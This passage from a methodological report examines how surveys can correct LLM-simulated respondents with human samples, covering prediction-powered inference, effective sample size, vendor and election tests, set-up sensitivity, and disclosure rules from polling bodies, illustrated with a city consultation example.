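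To correct for a model's labelling errors, Ludwig and colleagues propose checking a random subset of its labels by hand. In simulations with 5,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, they used human labels for 250. The corrected estimates were almost unbiased whichever model and prompt they used, and more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. A subset of 125 gave similar results. Labelling a bill's topic is much easier than predicting someone's opinion, so the gain in precision may be smaller in surveys. Ludwig and colleagues apply the same reasoning to simulated respondents, which they think can amplify a human sample but not fully replace one.

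### Subtracting the average error

The best-known form of this correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) points out that for averages it follows the logic of the difference estimator, an older method from classical survey statistics.

Suppose the city interviews 200 randomly chosen residents. It also simulates those 200 people and 100,000 others, using the same kind of persona for everyone. Let y be a person's answer, 1 for "in favour" and 0 for "against", and ŷ the simulated answer for that person's persona. The corrected estimate is

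θ̂ = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the N simulated residents and the second over the n people interviewed.

By chance, the 200 people include only 128 from group A, when 140 would be proportionate. Of the 200, 118 (59%) are in favour, 90 from group A and 28 from group B. Of their simulated counterparts, 129 (64.5%) are in favour. The simulation is 5.5 points too high for these people, and subtracting this from the silicon sample's 69.5% gives 64%. That is closer to the true 61% than the uncorrected simulation, but further from it than the 59% from the interviews alone.

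The correction overshoots because the simulation exaggerates the difference between the districts. It correctly indicates that the 200 people include too few supporters, but makes the shortage look larger than it is. Later versions therefore give the simulated answers a weight λ between 0 and 1:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ yⱼ + λ [(1/N) Σ ŷᵢ − (1/n) Σ ŷⱼ].

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human answers, and with λ = 1, it matches the first formula. The estimate is most precise when λ equals the covariance of the real and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated ones, which is about 0.25 in the city.

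| Estimate | In favour | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people alone | 59% | 6.8 points |
| Correction with full weight | 64% | 8.1 points |
| Correction with the best weight | 60.3% | 6.6 points |
| 200 people, weighted by district | 60.9% | 6.5 points |

The last row uses no simulation and only gives each district its proper share, as pollsters routinely do, yet it is slightly more precise. In this example, the simulated answers contain no information about the real ones beyond what the district already provides. A simulation is worth adding only if it predicts differences between people that the usual weighting misses.

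### What the correction assumes

Above all, the people interviewed must be a random sample of the population. Suppose the city recruits them through a cycling club's newsletter, and 80% are in favour, compared with 69.5% of their simulated counterparts. The first formula would then raise the estimate for the whole city to 80%, because it treats the cyclists' enthusiasm as an error in the model. Weighting can help if it makes the sample representative, but Wei and Zhu stress that the method does not itself correct for people who refuse to take part or cannot be reached.

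The personas must describe that same population, and the researcher must build them all the same way. If the city gave the model interview transcripts for the 200 people but only census facts for the other 100,000, it would measure the error of one simulation and subtract it from the results of another. Detailed digital twins are therefore hard to use here, since few cities have transcripts for thousands of residents they haven't questioned about the plan.

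The human answers used for the correction can't also be used to train the model. A model trained on them will make unusually small errors on those answers, so the correction will be too small for everyone else.

### How many interviews a simulation is worth

With a very large simulated sample, the variance of the corrected estimate is Var(y − λŷ)/n. At the best weight, this becomes

(1 − r²) Var(y)/n,

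where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers across people, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, show. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as one from n/(1 − r²) people without a simulation. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size.

| Correlation | 200 people are worth | Margin of error at 61% |
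|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 6.8 points |
| 0.2 | 208 | 6.6 points |
| 0.4 | 238 | 6.2 points |
| 0.6 | 313 | 5.4 points |
| 0.8 | 556 | 4.1 points |

At 0.2, roughly the correlation found for digital twins, the whole simulation is worth eight interviews.

Only the correlation between simulated and human answers matters here, so a model whose answers are 20 points too high for everybody does no harm. A model that gives everyone the same answer adds nothing, even if that answer is the human average. The loss of variety in simulated answers therefore also makes them less useful for correction.

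Measured gains are small. Ye and Yoganarasimhan applied the method to 68 questions from the Twin-2K-500 data and found that the best weight reduced the variance by 4.1% on average. For 26 of the questions, the best weight was zero, so the twins did not help. Giving the twins full weight would have increased the average variance by 12%.

Wei and Zhu tested 83 outcomes from two large US surveys, one on health and one mostly on opinions. The best language models increased the effective sample size by 2.6% for health and 2.8% for opinions. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys increased it by 12.2% and 7.5%.

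Language models compete better with conventional models when a question has no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health correlated at 0.44 with the real answers. A conventional model needed almost 1,000 training answers to match that.

A survey with several questions can reduce error further by adjusting how many people are asked each one. Ye and Yoganarasimhan show that, if all questions matter equally and cost the same to ask, this number should be proportional to the square root of the variance left after the correction. If that variance is 0.24 for the question about the car-free centre and 0.06 for one about buses, the city should ask twice as many people about the centre. The researchers predicted the remaining variance from older questions. Compared with asking equal numbers and using no simulation, their method reduced the average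 squared error by 11.4% in one data set and 10.5% in another. The correction alone accounted for 3.6 and 1.5 percentage points of these reductions.

### Correcting four kinds of simulation

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared four ways of simulating respondents, before and after correction. They used three questions put to Americans: what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices kept their political views out of major cases. The models were GPT-4o mini and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. For the correction, the researchers had 100 human answers to each question.

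The errors below are percentages of the true average, so an estimate of 110 for a true average of 100 has an error of 10%.

| Simulation | Error, uncorrected | Error, full weight | Error, best weight | Gain in effective sample size, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Personas based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Model trained on the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
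| Model trained on other surveys | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

Most of the large reduction in error is due to the 100 people. The average best weights were only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the corrected estimates relied mainly on the human answers. A plain average of those answers would have had no systematic error either. The last column is a better measure of what the simulations added. The largest average gain for a single question was 14%, for diet. With full weight, the effective sample size was 32% to 43% smaller than with people alone.

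### Dividing human answers between training and correction

A researcher with more human answers could use some of them to fine-tune the model and the rest for the correction. Krsteski and colleagues tried this with 1,000 answers to the diet question, using 10% to 80% of them for fine-tuning. The error was lowest with 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Larger shares for fine-tuning appeared to offer more precision, but the results became less certain and the error grew. They recommend keeping 60% to 80% for the correction, though they tested this on only one question.

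*Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (Ye, Zhao and Wang, 2025) derives when such a split gives a more precise result than averaging all the human answers. The fine-tuned model has to explain a larger share of the variance than the share of human answers used to train it. If the city uses 200 of its 1,000 answers for training, the model has to explain more than 20% of the variance, which requires a correlation above about 0.45. A model with a correlation of only 0.2 explains 4%, so it would have to reach that correlation with fewer than 40 training answers.

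They also recommend training the model to make its errors as similar as possible, because ordinary training penalises a constant error that the correction would remove anyway. On a set of wine reviews, the complete method needed 48% to 54% fewer human ratings than a plain average to reach the same accuracy. Opinions are probably harder to predict from a persona than wine ratings are from a review, so a survey may gain much less. With very few human answers, correcting a prompted model worked better than fine-tuning it first.

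### Small groups

A sample of 200 people contains about 60 from group B. If 40% of them support the closure, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. Even a simulation with a correlation of 0.6 would reduce this only to about 10 points.

The correlation also has to hold within the group. It is 0.24 across the whole city, but all of that comes from the difference between the districts. Within group B it is zero, so the simulation adds nothing. Wei and Zhu warn that with very few people the correction can become unstable and its margin of error unreliable.

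The city also can't apply the citywide correction to each group. Subtracting the citywide error of 8.5 points from group B's 10% would leave 1.5%, even further from the true 40%. Krsteski and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they used an overall correction to adjust the diet estimates for seven groups. The estimates for six groups improved, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

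### Errors that remain

The method corrects a constant bias in the overall result. Suppose the simulated residents agree with an interviewer who hopes they will support the closure, and support comes out 8.5 points too high. Researchers can estimate that error using a random sample of people who were asked a neutral question, then subtract it, leaving only sampling error.

The correction may make the overall result accurate, but the simulated sample still contains far too few dissenters. Krsteski and colleagues note that the individual simulated answers stay as biased as before. The city can correct the share of each answer separately, but the estimates for rare answers depend entirely on the human interviews. If 3% of residents say "don't know" and no simulated resident does, the best weight for the simulated answers is zero and the estimate is the human share, with a margin of error of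 more than 2 percentage points at 200 interviews.

Drift within an interview makes correction harder because the error changes as the conversation goes on. In the earlier example, the simulation was right at the start but 14 points too high by the end, so a correction measured at the start would not change the final answers. To correct those, the city would need human answers from the same point in the interview, after the same questions.

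Qualitative work has no average error to subtract. If none of the simulated van drivers mentions that customers expect deliveries before eight, correcting the level of support will not reveal it. The 200 human interviews might, if the interviewer also asks people for their reasons.

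## Deciding what simulated respondents can be used for and what to report

How well a simulation has to perform depends on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone would notice it in time. If a simulated van driver never mentions early deliveries, the omission does little harm when the council also interviews real drivers, but a business could lose customers if the council relies on the simulation alone.

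### Five uses and the test for each

The table puts five uses in order of risk, starting with the lowest.

| Use | Who would notice an error | Failure that matters most | Test to pass first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a questionnaire | The researcher, before any resident sees it | Simulated residents understand questions that confuse real ones | Find most of the faults that the researcher has planted in a draft |
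| Generating hypotheses | Whoever runs the follow-up study with people | Objections held by a minority are missing | Reproduce the objections that residents raised to an earlier plan |
| Forecasting a heavily polled topline | Everyone, once the next poll or vote count is out | The model repeats old results | Come closer to new results than the latest published poll does |
| Estimating a small group | Usually nobody | Over-determination | Beat the topline as an estimate for that group, on questions people have answered |
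| Replacing a consultation | Residents, after the decision | The people affected have no say | No test of accuracy is enough |

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) is a task force report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters. It ranks uses of simulated answers in a similar way, with the least risk in testing a questionnaire, more in filling gaps in human data, and the most in replacing human respondents altogether.

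A model can run through a questionnaire hundreds of times, so it is good at finding routing errors, such as a question about parking that appears for people without a car. It is less useful for checking wording, because it can easily answer a question containing a term like "modal shift" that many residents do not understand.

Some encouraging evidence supports using simulated respondents to explore hypotheses. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) cites a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated 70 survey experiments. Its estimates of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones but tended to be too large. A simulation is therefore useful for deciding which message to test on people first, but not for predicting how large the message's effect will be.

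Rothschild and colleagues suspect that models are worst at simulating the groups that are most expensive to interview.

### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, tried to build the strongest simulation it could. It drew 1,000 profiles from US census data and used interviews with about 15,000 people to predict each profile's party, ideology and 2024 vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated person was to choose each answer to 16 questions.

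The average error was 6.6 points. The errors on approval of Donald Trump and the vote for Congress were about 2 points, close to the chance difference between two polls of 1,000 people. The largest errors were on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela (12.8 points), the federal budget (11.0) and voting for a third-party candidate (10.1).

Novelty explains only part of this pattern. The US operation in Venezuela took place after the model was trained, but statehood for Washington, D.C. is an old issue and the simulation's estimate was still off by 8.8 points. A respondent's party predicts answers on such subjects less well than it predicts presidential approval. In an earlier Verasight test with a simpler method, the average error was 14.5 points across 52 questions, most of them on non-political subjects such as health care, education and technology. A seller's accuracy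 on presidential approval is therefore weak evidence that its simulation will be accurate on a question about a car-free centre.

Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Having the model reason step by step about each person reduced it more, from about 8.0 to 6.7.

The results by party were less accurate than the toplines, with errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated partisans were too evenly divided, whereas many other simulations make them too uniform. This may be because the model gave its answers as probabilities, which tend to overstate disagreement.

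StatSocial's *The proof behind the panel* (2026), a brochure for commercial digital twins, reports much better results, with an average error of 3.3 points across more than 40 studies. The comparison figures come from published sources such as Gallup, Pew and the census, so they may have been in the model's training data.

StatSocial also advertises that its twins came within 0.7 points of each candidate's share in the 2024 presidential election. The twins put Trump 0.1 points ahead, while his actual lead was 1.5 points. StatSocial gives no date for the simulation, and by 2026 the election result had been public for more than a year. A buyer who wants to check either company's claims can send it a few questions from an unpublished poll.

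### Two tests on the 2026 elections

For its Senate test, Verasight had a GPT-6 model simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states and finalized the forecasts five weeks before election day. It then used preliminary results to compare the forecasts with polling averages from the same date.

| | Synthetic data | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
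| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error without that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The first row is the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. The third row follows from the first two, because the mean squared error is the squared average lean plus the variance around it. About half of the polls' advantage came from leaning less towards the Republicans. With only 14 races, all in the same year, this is modest evidence that polls are better and no evidence that a simulation can replace them.

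The simulation also depended heavily on human data. Verasight had adjusted the simulated electorate to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on party identification. Even so, the simulation understated the differences between demographic groups, and its errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

An academic test produced an error in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated voters for the House of Representatives elections. They gave the personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Some of that gap may be polling error, since polls underestimated Democrats in the Senate races. But the two simulations do not share a bias that a researcher could subtract.

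### How much the set-up changes the answer

Two competent researchers can simulate the same people and get opposite results by choosing different settings. Cummins simulated 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or amount of reasoning, the demographic details, and whether the questions came together or separately. The real people had completed two questionnaires, on whether the world is just and on their gut feelings about Black and White Americans. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

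Temperature alone could change the conclusion. With one GPT-3.5 set-up, the correlation was 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. No set-up was best on every measure, because those that ranked people well often did badly on others.

The sample has only 85 people, so the true human correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45. The small sample does not explain why the simulated results differed between set-ups, since every set-up simulated the same people.

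Cummins then used 66 set-ups to repeat part of the original silicon-sample study by Argyle and colleagues. This part tested whether pairs of answers, such as church attendance and vote, were as closely related in the simulation as among people. In the original data, the pattern of simulated relationships correlated at 0.72 with the human pattern. In the 53 set-ups that gave enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

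Cummins recommends preregistration, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results. The plan should state what the simulation is for, which human data it has to match and how the researcher will measure success. It should also list the plausible set-ups, and the researcher should report results for all of them.

The researcher can choose a set-up on one half of the human sample and test it on the other half, but a few dozen people are too few for choosing one. When Cummins tried this with the 85 people, the best set-up gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, close to the human figure of 0.165, but −0.02 in the second half, where the human figure was 0.357. With the 500 people in the repeat of Argyle's study, the chosen set-up performed much more consistently, with 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second.

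Suppose the city tries two models, three temperatures, two lengths of persona and two answer formats, which makes 24 set-ups. Across them, support for the car-free centre ranges from 54% to 79%. A researcher who had already seen the poll could pick a set-up that gives 61% and present it as an accurate simulation. Registering the main set-up before the poll begins prevents this.

Preregistration offers less protection with simulated respondents than with people, because someone can run all 24 set-ups first and then register the one whose result the council would like. Publishing the results of all 24 makes that choice visible.

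### Measurement or forecast?

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), by Anthis and colleagues, argues for simulation, especially for pilot work, and presents the remaining difficulties as five problems that researchers can solve as methods and models improve. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) is more cautious, and separates correctable mistakes in study design from model limits that researchers cannot fix. If simulated people systematically behave differently from real ones, a pattern in their answers may reflect the model rather than society. The disagreement matters less for pilot work, because a study with people follows.

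Some pollsters refuse to replace people at all. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who is in charge of methods at Pew, says, "We only interview real people." Kennedy thinks AI may imitate people's answers more accurately in time, but argues that polls exist to ask people for their views and give them a voice. NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* takes a similar position, and FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why a site that averages polls leaves simulated ones out. Pew and NORC run human panels, so they too have something to lose if simulations replace people. But Kennedy's argument about giving people a voice would apply even if simulations were perfectly accurate.

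Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A forecast predicts something that people will later count, such as votes, and can be made without talking to voters. A measurement has to capture something that exists now, such as the share of residents who support a plan. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and thinks the real dispute is about measurement. Verasight also calls simulated results predictions.

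Recht points out that ordinary polls also rely partly on models, which pollsters use to correct for the people who do not answer. But polls also collect real answers, which can contradict the pollster's model. If the council announces a new parking fee tomorrow, next week's poll will include residents' reactions, whereas a simulation can only infer them from how people have reacted elsewhere. The city could therefore publish a simulated figure as a forecast of what a poll would find, provided it then runs the poll, but not as a finding about what residents think.

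### Dissent and public consultation

A consultation should bring out objections, so a method that tends to lose them is poorly suited to it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a test for this failure. A model receives the profile of a group, such as young women in American cities, and the percentages of real members who gave each answer to earlier questions. It then predicts the percentages for a question it has not seen. The score depends on how close its predictions are to the answers of real participants in the project's international surveys about AI. A model that assigns everyone the majority answer scores badly, even if it has identified that answer correctly.

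The project was still piloting the test and had no results to report. The test also covers only stated percentages, so a good score would not show that a silicon sample contains enough dissenters.

Even a perfect score would not justify cancelling a public meeting. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) notes that there is no agreed standard for "representative enough", and that a consultation gets much of its legitimacy from hearing the people a decision affects. A real van driver can propose a delivery window before eight, come back if the council ignores the proposal, and take the council's response into account when voting.

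### What professional bodies require

Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, revised in June 2026, participants and respondents are human beings, and researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". Researchers must label simulated cases, explain how they produced them and report the number of human responses. They must also disclose what they used AI for and how people checked its work. The phrase "a survey of 100,000 simulated residents" would break these rules. "Simulated respondent" also fits them badly, so "AI-generated answers" is a safer term in a public report.

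Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting the number of simulated people, because the runs are not independent and the count depends on technical details such as how often the software retries a question. A large number would also impress readers without making the result more accurate. For studies meant to be reproducible, they want researchers to also report the model, the prompts, the dates of use and whether the system retained information from earlier conversations. Researchers who use a vendor's platform should state which of these details they do not know.

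The ICC/ESOMAR (2025) international code for market research is less strict about wording. Researchers have to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas, and how far people supervised the work. When they publish, they have to disclose AI that played "a significant role", which leaves room for argument about what is significant. The code encourages clients and researchers to write compliance into their contracts, which is worth doing because a seller of simulated panels may not belong to any professional body. ESOMAR has also published lists of questions for buyers of AI services and synthetic data, according to Research World's *World Standards Day 2025* (2025).

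Digital twins also raise a consent problem. Courtright's *Code in Action* applies the rules of the Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers. People who answered a survey may not expect a company to build a simulation from their answers, so the consent form should mention it. If the city wants to turn its 200 interviews into twins, it should first ask the residents it interviewed.

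### A reporting checklist for the city

The checklist combines these disclosure rules with the tests for sycophancy, persona drift and missing minority views. The city's entries use the figures from the running example, with a few invented details.

| Item | What the city reports |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To test the questionnaire and collect possible objections, not to estimate support |
| Name | "AI-generated answers", never "poll" or "survey" |
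| Responsibility | The council paid; its research office ran the simulation |
| Human respondents | 1,000 randomly selected residents: 700 in group A and 300 in group B, with interview dates |
| Model | Name, exact version, dates of use and temperature; memory and web search switched off |
| Personas | Age, gender, district, work and household from census data; no traits written by a model |
| Questions | Full prompts; one question per conversation, both directions of each statement, both orders of the answers |
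| Plan | Purpose, measure of success and 24 set-ups, registered before the poll |
| Results of all set-ups | 54% to 79% in favour; 69.5% in the registered main set-up |
| Topline | 69.5% in favour, against 61% (±3 points) among people |
| Groups | A: 95%, against 70% (±3.4). B: 10%, against 40% (±5.5) |
| Minority views | 65 in 1,000 disagree with their group's majority, against 330 among people; 18% of rare answers recovered |
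| Acquiescence | Agreement with a statement and its reverse adds up to 115%, against 106% among people |
| Sycophancy | Not tested; the prompts contained no opinion and did not name the council |
| Persona drift | Not tested, because every conversation had only one question |
| Refusals | None in either group |
| Human checks | Two researchers read 200 answers and checked how the script had recorded them |
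| Consent | No data from identifiable residents in the prompts |
| Limits | Far too little disagreement within both groups; all published percentages come from the poll |
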